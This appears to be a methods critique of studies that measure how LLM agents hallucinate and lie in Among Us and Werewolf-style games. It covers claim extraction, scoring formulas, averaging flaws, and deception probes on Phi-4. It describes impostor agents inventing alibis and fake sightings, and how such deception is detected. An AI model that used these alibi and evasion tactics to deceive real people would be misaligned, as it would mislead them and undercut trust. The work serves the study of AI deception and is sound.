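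### Splitting a speech into claims

The extraction prompt contains the speaker's name, the tick of the meeting, the names of the rooms and players, and the speech. It defines five types of claim, with routes as a special kind of location claim.

| Type | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "Diana was in Security" | Whether Diana was in that room during the window |
| Location (route) | "I went from Cafeteria to Weapons" | Whether the speaker was in those rooms in that order |
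| Sighting | "I saw Diana in Security" | Whether the speaker and Diana could see each other there |
| Activity | "I was doing a task in Weapons" | Whether the log has matching task or movement events |
| Accusation | "I think it's Charlie" | Whether Charlie is the impostor, and what the accuser had to go on |
| Defence | "Bob was with me, so he's clear" | Yuan and colleagues describe no test |

Extracting a route as a single claim affects the error rate. If Alice describes a route of four rooms and gets one wrong, that counts as one false claim out of one. If the model had extracted each room as a separate claim, one out of four would be false.

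The paper doesn't explain how the extractor should treat a speaker quoting someone else, and none of the claim types covers what a speaker heard. If Bob says "Alice saw Diana in Weapons", the extractor might leave the remark out or record a location claim that Diana was in Weapons. If it records the claim and Diana was never there, Bob's error rate goes up even though he quoted Alice correctly. The GPT-5.5 crew member who backed up Alice's sighting of Diana made a remark of this kind.

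For each accusation, the program checks whether the suspect really was the impostor, which was true less than half the time. It separately classifies the source of the evidence. An accusation counts as directly observed if the accuser had seen the suspect, had been at the scene of the kill or had called the meeting. Otherwise, the program checks whether another player had already named the same suspect in that meeting.

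By this test, 45.0% of accusations were based on direct observation, 43.4% followed another player's testimony and 11.5% had neither basis. The standard for direct observation is low, since having seen Charlie seems to be enough, even if he was doing nothing suspicious.

### Turning phrases into ticks

Some speakers give tick numbers, but others use phrases such as "at the start", "this round", "the whole time" or "when I found the body". A few of these refer to an obvious period. "When I found the body" means the tick of the report, and "this round" runs from the previous meeting, or the start of the game if there was none, to the current meeting.

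"At the start" has no obvious end, so whoever writes the program has to choose one. Suppose Alice leaves Cafeteria at tick 2, reaches Weapons at tick 4 and later says "I was in Weapons at the start". Her claim is false if "the start" means ticks 0 to 2 and true if it means ticks 0 to 4. Yuan and colleagues give examples of such phrases but not the tick ranges they chose for them.

### The tests and the verdicts

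Let $L_p(t)$ be the room that player $p$ is in at tick $t$, with no value while $p$ is in a corridor or dead. The paper describes the tests in words. For a window from tick $a$ to tick $b$, a simple way to write them is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{location:}\quad & L_p(t) = r \ \text{ for some } t \in [a,b] \\
\text{route:}\quad & L_p(t_i) = r_i \ \text{ for some } a \le t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k \le b \\
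\text{sighting:}\quad & L_s(t) = L_q(t) = r \ \text{ for some } t \in [a,b]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $s$ is the speaker and $q$ is the player whom $s$ claims to have seen. A full version of the sighting test would also follow the order of events within a tick.

Yuan and colleagues define a spatial hallucination as a claim that contradicts the speaker's own trajectory. This definition covers "I was in Weapons", but the program has to check "Diana was in Weapons" against Diana's trajectory.

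Each claim then gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Counts as checkable | Counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The log supports the claim | Yes | No |
| False | The log contradicts it | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong room | The activity is right but the place is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss | A claim about duration holds for only part of the time | Yes | No |
| Unverifiable | Nothing in the log can settle it | No | No |

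If $T$, $F$, $W$ and $M$ are the numbers of true, false, wrong-room and near-miss verdicts on the crew's location and sighting claims, the spatial hallucination rate is

$$H = \frac{F + W}{T + F + W + M}.$$

The impostor's "deception rate" counts only false verdicts and divides them by all the impostor's checkable claims, including those about activities. Because the crews' rate uses a different formula, the impostors' average of 22.1% is not directly comparable with the crews' 15.1%.

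### A worked example

Here is an invented log in which Alice is a crew member and Charlie is the impostor.

| Tick | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The game starts with Alice in Cafeteria, and Diana and Charlie in Security |
| 2 | Alice leaves Cafeteria for Weapons, with two ticks to walk |
| 3 | Charlie kills Diana in Security |
| 6 | Eve reports Diana's body, and a meeting begins |

The program can work out from these four events where Alice and Diana were at every tick. It counts Alice as being in Cafeteria at tick 2 because she was there when the tick began.

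| Tick | Alice | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cafeteria | Security |
| 1 | Cafeteria | Security |
| 2 | Cafeteria | Security |
| 3 | Corridor | Killed in Security |
| 4 | Weapons | Dead |
| 5 | Weapons | Dead |
| 6 | Weapons | Dead |

At the meeting, Alice makes four statements.

| Statement | Type and window | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in Cafeteria at the start." | Location, ticks 0 to 2 | Alice was in Cafeteria | True |
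| "I was in Medbay at tick 4." | Location, tick 4 | Alice was in Weapons | False |
| "I saw Diana in Weapons at tick 5." | Sighting, tick 5 | Diana had died in Security at tick 3 | False |
| "I was planning to check Navigation next." | None | The log contains no plans | Unverifiable |

The log can settle three of the four statements, and two of those three are false:

$$H = \frac{2 + 0}{1 + 2 + 0 + 0} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 67\%.$$

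The extractor would probably have dropped the remark about Navigation, because it is prompted to omit claims that nobody can verify. Dropping it has the same effect on the rate as marking it unverifiable.

Some misleading statements would lower Alice's rate. Suppose she adds, "I was in Weapons the whole time". She was there for three of the seven ticks, so the claim is a near miss. It goes into the denominator but doesn't count as an error, so her rate falls from 67% to 50%, even though the statement gives her a false alibi for tick 3, when Diana died.

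A lucky guess would have the same effect. If Alice adds "Diana was in Security at tick 2", the claim is true and her rate again falls to 50%, although she was in Cafeteria and couldn't have seen Diana. If she says "I saw Diana in Security at tick 2" instead, the claim is false and her rate rises to 75%.

The wording of a statement can also keep an error out of the spatial hallucination rate, which covers only location and sighting claims. If Alice did a task in Weapons at tick 5 but says "I was doing a task in Medbay", she has made an activity claim, and the verdict is "wrong room". Her error doesn't count toward the rate unless the extractor also records a location claim.

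### Averaging over games

QUACK's 15.1% is an average of per-game rates, so it can differ from the share of all claims that were wrong. Suppose a crew makes 2 checkable claims in one game and gets 1 wrong, then makes 20 in the next and gets 2 wrong. The average of the two rates is 30%, but only 3 of the 22 claims, or about 14%, were wrong.

A game with no checkable claims has no rate, because the denominator is zero, so the program should leave it out of the average. The published results suggest that QUACK's software counted such games as 0% instead. Every checkable claim by an impostor is judged true, false, wrong room or near miss, so if games without such claims are left out, the average shares of the four verdicts should add up to 100%. The true and false shares alone add up to between 96.7% and 100% in four of the nine pairings and between 82.9% and 89.6% in three others, but to only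 50.0% when Claude plays both sides and 55.3% when Claude's crew faces Gemini.

Wrong-room and near-miss verdicts could account for the difference only if they made up nearly half of the impostor's claims in those two pairings, but they made up at most about 17% in any other pairing. More likely, the impostor made no checkable claims in nearly half of those games, and the software recorded each such game as zero in both averages.

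If the software treats crews the same way, their error rates are also too low, especially for Claude. That would explain why Claude's crews had the lowest rate of false location and sighting claims (11.5%) but also the lowest share of true claims of all types (69.6%, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.5 and 81.7% for Gemini).

Claude's apparent lead in accuracy may therefore be partly an effect of the averaging. Some of the lead remains in the pairings where the totals look nearly complete. Against GPT-5.5 as the impostor, Claude's crew was wrong 12.6% of the time and Gemini's crew 15.5%, but the intervals for those figures overlap widely. Recomputing the rates from the released logs without the empty games would settle the question.

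### Comparing sets of rooms

The agreement score in AmongUs-X, which Mirakhor calls alibi grounding, is simpler. Let $C$ be the set of rooms that an agent claims during the discussion and $V$ the set of rooms it visited. The score is the number of rooms in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$A = \frac{|C \cap V|}{|C \cup V|}.$$

Alice visited Cafeteria and Weapons, so $V$ has two rooms. The table compares her scores for five possible speeches with the verdicts that a claim-by-claim check would give.

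| Alice's speech | Claim-by-claim verdict | Room overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in Cafeteria, then Weapons." | True | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| "I was in Weapons at tick 5." | True | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| "I was in Weapons, then Cafeteria." | False | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| "I was in Cafeteria, then Medbay." | False | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| "I was in Cafeteria, then Weapons. Who was in Security?" | True | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The score doesn't account for time, so Alice gets full marks even if she describes her route in reverse order. She gets only half marks if she truthfully names just one room. The score in the last row depends on what counts as a claimed room. Mirakhor's formal definition includes every room the agent mentions, so Alice would lower her score even by asking about the room with the body in it.

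A speaker who makes a false claim can therefore outscore one who makes none. Suppose two crew members each visit five rooms. One correctly names three of them and scores 3/5 = 0.60. The other correctly names four but adds one it never entered, and scores 4/6 ≈ 0.67. A low score could mean that the speaker made false claims, gave a short but truthful account, or was asked about other rooms.

Mirakhor also tried a version that gives partial credit for nearby rooms. It averages the walking distance from each claimed room to the nearest visited room, does the same in the other direction, and compares the total with the size of the map:

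$$A_{\text{graph}} = 1 - \frac{d(C \to V) + d(V \to C)}{2D}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two rooms that are furthest apart. Suppose Medbay and Weapons are each one step from Cafeteria, and $D$ is 4. If Alice claims Cafeteria and Medbay, both average distances are 0.5, and her score is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$. Her false claim about Medbay lowers her score by only 0.125, although a single wrong room can be enough to clear a killer.

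The overlap score does have one advantage over QUACK's rate, which doesn't penalise silence: a crew member who mentions no rooms scores zero.

AmongUs-X also checks individual claims that give a time, such as "I was in Admin at T2". The simulator looks up the speaker's position and marks the claim as a lie, confirmed or neither. But it gives these results to the other players during the game, and Mirakhor doesn't report an error rate based on them.

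### Having a model judge the dialogue

Two 2026 studies of Among Us used a language model to label what players said, following a codebook that defined each category. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Google's Gemini sorted 34,882 meeting utterances by type of speech. It also labelled deceptive utterances as falsification (stating something known to be false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) or equivocation (being misleadingly vague). It classed 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation and 2.2% as falsification.

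The 2.2% doesn't measure how often players said something untrue. The codebook's example of falsification is "I was in Medbay the whole time", with a note that the speaker was in Electrical. Without the note, the line looks like an ordinary alibi. The study's account of the labelling doesn't mention comparing statements with players' movements, so Gemini may have had no way to recognise a confident false alibi. The definition also excludes honest mistakes, because the speaker has to know the statement is false.

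Giving each utterance a single label hides the claims inside it. If Alice says "I saw Diana in Weapons, so let's check there", she is making a factual claim and proposing an action. Gemini labeled 98% of utterances as directives (attempts to get others to do something), and many of those may also have contained claims about where players were.

Gemini's labels for type of deception matched those of human coders on 86% of a 50-utterance sample, while the two human coders matched each other on 73%. Over three runs, Gemini gave the same deception label every time to 87.2% of utterances, but the same speech label to only 40.9%. Neither comparison tests whether a label fits where the player was.

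The judge in *Lies We Can See*, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, has more information. To identify deceptive actions, it can use the impostor's chosen action, stated reason and private note on its intentions, such as that it is faking a task to look busy. Two of the study's authors annotated 48 game logs by hand and drew up a codebook of 23 deceptive acts, which the judge then applied to the remaining logs.

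In 192 games, the judge found 692 invented alibis and 369 cases of fake eyewitness testimony. These counts can't be turned into an error rate without the number of true alibis and sightings. It is also unclear what the score of 0.709 for the judge's agreement with human annotators measures, because the introduction calls it a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but a later section calls it a Spearman correlation.

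A model judge is still useful for statements that the log can't settle. "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" may be evasive without being false, and deciding whether it is evasive requires some interpretation. But when a statement names a player, a room and a time, checking it against the log is more reliable than asking a model whether it sounds deceptive.

### What the log has to contain

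A claim-by-claim check is possible only if the engine saves enough information during the game. To test every kind of claim described here, the log needs:

- the map, the lengths of the corridors, and every player's role and starting room
- every move, including moves through vents and journeys that a meeting cuts short
- every kill, body report, ejection and relocation, with its tick and room
- progress on tasks, with the room, for checking claims about activities
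- the order of events within each tick
- every speech word for word, with the speaker, the meeting and the speaking order
- what each agent could see at each tick

Visibility is fairly easy to reconstruct in QUACK, because players see only what is in their own room and who enters or leaves it. It is much harder in the Minecraft game of *Lies We Can See*, whose first-person mode gives an agent another player's position only if that player is in front of it, within 36 blocks, and not behind a wall. Two players can therefore be in the same room without either seeing the other, and a program that checked only which rooms they were in would wrongly support a claimed sighting. The program would also need the players' exact positions, the direction each was facing, and the locations of walls.

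In most of that study's games, agents instead had the list of last known positions, which updates whenever a player is within about 96 blocks, even behind a wall. If Alice reads there that Diana is in Storage and then says "I saw Diana in Storage", her statement would be false under a strict line-of-sight test, even though it accurately reports the information in the harness's list.

The safest approach is to save the exact text and images in each prompt, including the agent's memory. A researcher who has only the players' positions can show that Alice was wrong about Diana, but can't tell whether her notes were wrong too.

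## How far the automatic check can be trusted

When the software in QUACK marks a claim false, the crew member may have been wrong or the software may have misjudged the claim. Yuan and colleagues checked a sample by hand and concluded that their failure rates "reflect agent behavior rather than verification noise". But when they used a different model to extract the claims from the same speeches, the crew's measured error rate rose by nine points.

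### What 200 claims can show

A person checked 200 random claims of all five types to see whether each claim matched the speech and whether its verdict matched the log. Both were right for 199 of them (99.5%). A person also listed every claim in 20 speeches to find out how many the extractor misses. The extractor had found 220 of the 223.

The checker judged 199 of 200 claims correctly, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives that share an upper limit above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for samples smaller than a few hundred. The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives 97.2% to 99.99% for the share of claims judged correctly and 96.1% to 99.7% for the share of the 223 claims that were found. The second interval is still too narrow because the claims came from only 20 speeches, and an extractor that misreads one speaker's style will probably miss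 several claims in the same speech.

The hallucination rate of 15.1% could be noticeably too high even if the check's error rate is only 1% or 2%, because the hallucination rate depends on a small subset of verdicts, those that find a crew member's location or sighting claim wrong. If half of the 200 claims were checkable location and sighting claims by crew members, only about 15 of them would have had such a verdict. Even if all 15 verdicts were right, the 95% interval would allow up to 22% of such verdicts to be wrong, which would lower the hallucination rate from 15.1% to 11.8%.

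The hand check also did not test how the extractor divided a speech into claims. A person checking a four-room route would mark the extraction as faithful whether it listed one claim about the whole route or four claims about one room each.

### A different extractor

Yuan and colleagues tested the extractor by having two models extract claims from the same 30 games, in which GPT-5.5 played every seat. GPT-5.5 found 60.4 claims per game and Claude Opus 4.7 found 71.6. The crew's measured spatial hallucination rate was 12.4% with GPT-5.5 as the extractor and 21.4% with Claude Opus 4.7. This 9-point difference is larger than the 5.8-point gap between the best and worst crews in the main experiment.

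The extra claims alone probably don't explain the rise. If location and sighting claims grew in proportion to the total, and the original ones kept their verdicts, about 70% of the new ones would have to be wrong. More likely, the two models also described the same remarks differently. Suppose Alice says, "I did my task in Weapons and passed Diana in Security." According to the log, she met Diana in Security at tick 3, Diana left at tick 4, and Alice reached Weapons at tick 5.

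| Part of the speech | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| The task in Weapons | Activity claim, outside the spatial rate | Location claim, "this round": true |
| Diana in Security | Sighting claim, "this round": true | Sighting claim, "after the task": false |
| Spatial hallucination rate | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

Extractor B treated the order in which Alice described events as the order in which they happened. She didn't say it was, but a person comparing either list with the speech might well accept that list.

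Yuan and colleagues stress that the accusation rates stayed stable when they changed the extractor, but this is not evidence that the spatial rate is reliable. Two extractors are much less likely to record an accusation differently, because they only have to identify the accuser and the suspect. The log supplies the suspect's role and most of the evidence about what the accuser saw. For a spatial claim, the extractor must also choose a type, a room and a time phrase, and a different choice for any of them can change the verdict or exclude the claim from the rate.

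Fact-checking software has the same difficulty. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the later check, and that the field lacks a standard way to compare methods of extracting claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares two ways of dividing up answers that a model wrote from supplied documents. Extracting claims sentence by sentence caught more of the unfaithful answers, while reading the whole answer first raised fewer false alarms. Claude may similarly have caught errors that GPT-5.5 missed, or it may have read things into the speeches. The hand check can't show which, because it covered only GPT-5.5's claims.

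Rates from two studies with different extractors are therefore not comparable, even if both use the same definition of an error. Comparing QUACK with AmongUs-X, for example, would require running the same extractor on both studies' meetings. Comparisons within QUACK are safer because every crew had the same extractor, but they still depend on the extractor being equally accurate on all three models' speech. The extractor swap covered only GPT-5.5's games, so it doesn't show whether Claude's crews would still have the lowest rate with Claude as the extractor.

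### Vague times and unsettled claims

Vague speakers have an advantage in QUACK's scoring. "I saw Diana in Security this round" is true if the two met there at any tick since the last meeting, while "I saw Diana in Security at tick 5" is true only if they met there at that tick. A crew that rarely gives times can therefore have a lower error rate than a more precise crew with equally good memories. Rerunning the check with narrower and wider windows would show how much the rate depends on the choice of windows, and would need no new model calls because the software saves the claims.

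Leaving out unverifiable claims also adds uncertainty. Suppose a crew makes 120 location and sighting claims, of which 85 are true, 15 are false and 20 are unverifiable. QUACK's rate would be 15%, or 15 of the 100 verifiable claims. The share of all 120 claims that were false could be from 12.5%, if all the unverifiable claims were true, to 29%, if they were all false.

The number of unverifiable verdicts would also understate how much the rate leaves out, because the extractor drops vague remarks before the software counts them. Models differ in which remarks they class as vague, which may be one reason Claude found more claims than GPT-5.5.

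### Games that count as zero

The published tables allow a closer test of whether the software counts games without checkable claims as 0%. If it does, each such game should lower the sum of the impostor's true and false shares by a fixed amount.

Each pairing has 30 games, so each game counted as zero in both averages would lower the total by 3.33 points. Near misses would lower it a little more. Their share follows roughly from what Yuan and colleagues call deception sophistication, the number of near misses divided by the combined number of near misses and false claims.

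| Crew | Impostor | Points missing from 100% | Whole games that fit | Points left over | Points expected from near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0 | 15 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7 | 13 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 17.1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
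| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the three pairings with no near misses, the shortfall equals exactly 15, 1 and 0 games. In five of the other six, near misses account for the remainder to within about 0.2 points. Wrong-room verdicts would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so about 40 of the 270 games seem to have been counted as zeros in the impostor's averages.

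This is still an inference from rounded averages. The released game logs contain only raw events, without the checking software's verdicts, so confirming it would require running the software or reading its code to see what it returns for a game with no claims. Programmers often make such functions return zero to avoid a crash from dividing by zero.

The impostor is instructed to describe its route and tasks, so it is also odd that it would have no checkable claims in half of the all-Claude games. The extractor may have failed on some speeches and returned an empty list. The hand check is evidence against frequent failures. If one speech in seven had come back empty, a random sample of 20 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. Reading the impostor's speeches from those 15 games would show what happened.

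The crews' averages seem to contain zeros too. Claude's crew told the truth in 52.0% of its checkable claims against Gemini, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 66.4%. An interval that wide over 30 games implies that the rate varied between games with a standard deviation of about 41 points. For Gemini's crew against Claude, the same calculation gives about 9 points. If a share $z$ of games counts as zero and the rest have similar rates, then

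$$z \approx \frac{\text{SD}^2}{\text{mean}^2 + \text{SD}^2}.$$

For Claude's crew against Gemini, $z$ is about 0.39, or 11 or 12 games. The crew's truthfulness in the other games would be about 85%, almost the same as the 84.4% that Claude's crew scored against GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough, because games with only one or two checkable claims could also spread the rates out.

Applying this correction to all nine pairings would raise the spatial hallucination rate of Claude's crews from 11.5% to about 14%. The rates for GPT-5.5's and Gemini's crews would both be between 17% and 18%. Claude's would still be the lowest, but the gap between it and GPT-5.5's would shrink from about five percentage points to three. The overall rate would be closer to one claim in six than one in seven.

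Empty games may also explain part of the extractor test's result. By the same estimate, the crew had no checkable claims in about four of the 30 all-GPT-5.5 games. If GPT-5.5 extracted nothing from those four, it found about 70 claims per game in the other 26, close to Claude's 71.6. But leaving those games out would raise the hallucination rate only from 12.4% to about 14.3%, so most of the rise to 21.4% would still come from differences in how the two models read the speeches.

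Zeros distort another of the paper's findings much more. Yuan and colleagues report that after a meeting in which the impostor told a checkable lie, the crew ejected it 75.2% of the time on average, but only 58.4% when Claude was the crew. In the all-Claude games the figure is 46.7%, or 14 out of 30. If 15 of those games had no impostor claims to check, the crew ejected the impostor in about 14 of the remaining 15. The low rate may therefore be due to a lack of extracted lies rather than a failure to catch liars.

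### Accusations before and after the revision

In the paper's first version, 53.5% of accusations were "unsupported", and Yuan and colleagues described manufactured suspicion as a consistent failure of all three models. The revised abstract gives 11.5%, because the revision separates accusations with no basis at all from those that follow another player's testimony (43.4%). The two categories total 54.9%, close to the original figure, so the drop comes from the new classification and not from any improvement in the agents.

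The new categories are an improvement, because a crew member who believes a witness isn't inventing evidence. But an accusation doesn't count as unsupported if an earlier player named the same suspect, even without evidence. Suppose Alice accuses Charlie on a hunch and three others follow her. Only Alice's accusation counts as unsupported, so the rate is 25%, although nobody saw anything. The 11.5% rate is therefore closer to the share of accusations that raise a new suspicion without evidence than to the share that lack good evidence.

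The revision also changed how the crews rank. Claude's crew against Gemini had the lowest unsupported rate of the nine pairings in the first version (45.3%) and the third highest in the revision (14.9%). This may be partly because the first version averaged rates over games, while the revision pools all accusations.

### A protocol for reporting these rates

To make their error rates comparable with those of other studies, researchers should extract the claims twice, with models from different developers, and publish both results. They should also save the speaker's exact words next to each claim, so that a person can quickly read the passages on which the two extractors disagree. QUACK's published prompt has the model extract only structured fields, such as a room and a time phrase. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026)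 has the model copy claims verbatim, so that the check applies to what the speaker asserted and not to a silently corrected paraphrase.

The main rate should be all wrong claims divided by all checkable claims, pooled across games so that games with few or no claims don't distort it. The study should also publish the number of games without checkable claims, the number of unverifiable claims, and the rate under narrow and wide time windows.

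The hand check should concentrate on false verdicts. If 200 randomly chosen false verdicts all turned out to be right, the 95% interval would put the share of mistaken ones below 2%. A separate sample of accepted claims would show how many errors the software misses. If $a$ is the share of false verdicts that are mistaken and $b$ is the share of accepted claims that are really wrong, the corrected rate is

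$$H_{\text{corrected}} = H(1-a) + (1-H)\,b.$$

With $H = 15\%$, $a = 10\%$ and $b = 2\%$, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out and the result is 15.2%.

Confidence intervals have to allow for the fact that claims from the same game tend to be wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error for grouped data:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\,\sum_{i<j} (x_{gi}-H)(x_{gj}-H)}$$

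Here SE is the ordinary standard error for independent claims, $x_{gi}$ is 1 if claim $i$ in game $g$ is wrong and 0 if it isn't, $H$ is the pooled error rate and $n$ is the number of claims. The added term compares every pair of claims from the same game, and it is positive when errors cluster within games. With 30 games of 30 claims each and 15% of the claims wrong, treating the claims as independent gives a margin of about 2.3 percentage points either way. A correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same game doubles that margin to 4.6 points.

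In simulations with 10,000 observations, *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that 95% intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value less than 95% of the time. QUACK's revised intervals account for the clusters by resampling whole seeds. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers the same resampling and also corrects for multiple comparisons. The correction matters here because nine pairings allow 36 comparisons, and about two of those would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

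Thirty games is a small sample even for these methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that clustered standard errors also fail in small samples, and favours a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own error rate. Playing more games would help more than extracting more claims from the same ones, because another forty claims from one bad game would add little information to the first twenty.

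## Telling a mistake from a lie

Even when the checking software correctly identifies a statement as false, the event log doesn't show why the agent made it. Yuan and colleagues classify false claims about place by the agent's role, counting a crew member's as hallucination and the impostor's as deception.

Two of the paper's examples are nearly identical apart from the speaker's role. The paper classifies the crew member's report of seeing Diana alive after her death as a hallucination. In another game, the impostor said that it had passed Security and that "Eve was alive there around tick 12", when Eve was already dead. The paper calls that a fabricated sighting.

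QUACK is probably right to count the claim about Eve as deception. The speaker was the game's only impostor, so it had killed her itself, and it went on to argue that a killer would never admit to having been in Security. But QUACK would also count it as deception if an impostor forgot when it left a room, and as hallucination if a crew member under suspicion invented an alibi.

### How much of the impostors' deception is error

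On average, 22.1% of the impostor's checkable claims were false. That figure isn't directly comparable with the crew's 15.1% because the two have different denominators. Without the roughly 40 empty games that seem to count as zeros, the impostor's average would be about 26%.

QUACK uses the same formula for both roles in one measure, the share of all checkable claims that the log supports. In four of the nine pairings, the impostor's average includes almost no empty games, and Claude and GPT-5.5 each play both roles across those four.

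| Model | Untrue claims as crew | Untrue claims as impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 25.2% against Gemini's crew, 23.6% against GPT-5.5's |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.4% | 23.8% against Gemini's crew, 25.7% against Claude's |

The averages are 16.5% for crews and 24.6% for impostors. Suppose that an impostor deliberately lies in a share $d$ of its claims and makes honest mistakes in the rest at the crew's rate $e$. Its total rate of untrue claims is then

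$$F = d + (1-d)\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{F-e}{1-e} = \frac{0.246-0.165}{1-0.165} \approx 0.10.$$

On these assumptions, the impostor lies in about 10% of its claims and is mistaken in about 15%, so roughly three-fifths of the claims that look like lies would be mistakes.

This estimate is rough because each figure in the table is uncertain by about four to six points either way, and impostors may not make mistakes at the same rate as the crew. Impostors visit more rooms than crew members do, so they have more to remember, but they also know who killed whom. If the software includes accusations, both columns also contain errors unrelated to place, because a lone impostor can only accuse innocent players and crew members often accuse them too.

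Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the impostors lie crudely, which they call "deception collapse". Only 1.3% of the impostors' deceptive claims were near misses, and the rest were plainly false. But only claims about duration can count as near misses. If an impostor lies that it was one room away from the body, the claim counts as plainly false, however believable it is. The 1.3% therefore partly reflects how seldom impostors make claims about duration.

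Honest mistakes would also make impostors look like crude liars, because an agent that confuses Medbay with Weapons makes a plainly false claim without trying to make it hard to disprove. Yuan and colleagues don't give the near-miss score for crews. If crews also scored 1% or 2%, the impostors' low score would not be evidence that they lie badly.

The score also misses deception by omission, which the impostor's instructions recommend ("mix real information with strategically omitted details"). An impostor that describes its real route but leaves out the kill misleads the others without making a false claim.

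Researchers could use the existing logs to test whether the impostors' false claims serve a purpose. A program could check whether each false claim, by an impostor or a crew member, places the speaker farther from the body, in space or time, than they really were. Deliberate alibis should do this much more often than honest mistakes. If the rate were the same for both roles, most of the impostors' false claims would probably be mistakes.

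### A definition from Werewolf

*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt to separate lies from hallucinations in these games. Seven copies of GPT-3.5 played Werewolf, a version of Mafia in which some villagers have secret powers. The researchers argued that a player who misstates its role or invents events to accuse someone is not hallucinating, because skilled human players do the same. They used the term only for statements that contradict themselves or the situation. For example, an ordinary villager might claim to have "verified" another player's role, which only the seer can do, or an agent asked whom to protect might choose someone to kill.

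Under this definition, a falsehood that serves the speaker's role is a tactic, and one that makes no sense is a hallucination. That works fairly well in Werewolf, which has no map. In a game with rooms, an impostor that says "Medbay" instead of "Weapons" has made a sensible statement that may be a lie or a mistake. QUACK's rule goes further than Xu and colleagues did, because it infers the motive from the role alone.

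The Werewolf games also show that players on the honest side bluff. In one game, the seer had learned overnight that Player 1 was a werewolf. It told the others that it suspected Player 1 for talking a lot, although it could not have heard anyone talk during the night. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a way to warn the village without revealing that it was the seer. QUACK's crew members have no secret powers to hide, so they have less reason to bluff, but nobody has measured how often they do.

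*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a lie more strictly, as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. An agent that states a false belief is inaccurate but can still be honest. Applying this definition to a claim about a meeting requires evidence of what the agent believed, which neither its role nor the event log provides.

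### Vague answers and false ones

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, the March 2026 study of 1,100 Among Us games between Llama 3.2 agents, found that over 90% of deceptive utterances were equivocation (misleading vagueness) rather than outright falsehoods. This seems to conflict with QUACK, which describes blunt, easily disproved lies.

The two studies count different things. QUACK's extractor leaves out vague remarks, so its deception rate excludes almost all equivocation. The Among Us study's labels apparently rest on the dialogue alone, so they would miss many confident false alibis. Suppose an impostor makes ten remarks, of which six are evasive, three are true statements about its route, and one is a false alibi.

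| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check against the log | Four checkable claims, one of them false | 25% deception, all of it plainly false |
| Labels from the dialogue alone | Six evasive remarks, with the alibi taken as true | 100% equivocation |

Both results describe the same speech, so an impostor can be mostly evasive and still get a quarter of its checkable claims plainly wrong. Llama 3.2 is also much weaker than QUACK's models and may simply produce more vague talk.

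Calling that vagueness deception also assumes the speaker meant to mislead. The study assigns deception types to both crew members and impostors, and equivocation is the most common type for both. But a crew member who answers vaguely may be accurately reporting a poor memory. If so, the labels count an honest admission of uncertainty as deception and a confident false memory as truth.

The researchers suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative. They found more equivocation in games with more ejections (correlation of 0.56) and interpret this as a response to suspicion. But each ejection requires a meeting, so games with more ejections also contain more speech of every kind. Equivocation did not predict who won.

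### What a probe can detect

A model's internal activity might reveal whether it treats its own statement as false. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this in a text version of the game of the same name, with five crew members and two impostors. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from the middle layer of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. The training data came from outside the game and included answers to factual questions from a model told to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

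The probes transferred well to the game. Their AUROC was over 95% even when they were applied only to the statement and not to the reasoning before it. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one.

However, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that their deception label correlates very strongly with being an impostor. Each agent's prompt includes its role, so a probe could score well by detecting that the model is playing an impostor. Like QUACK's rule, such a probe would flag an impostor's honest mistake as deception. The researchers acknowledge that their probes might work for uninteresting reasons like this.

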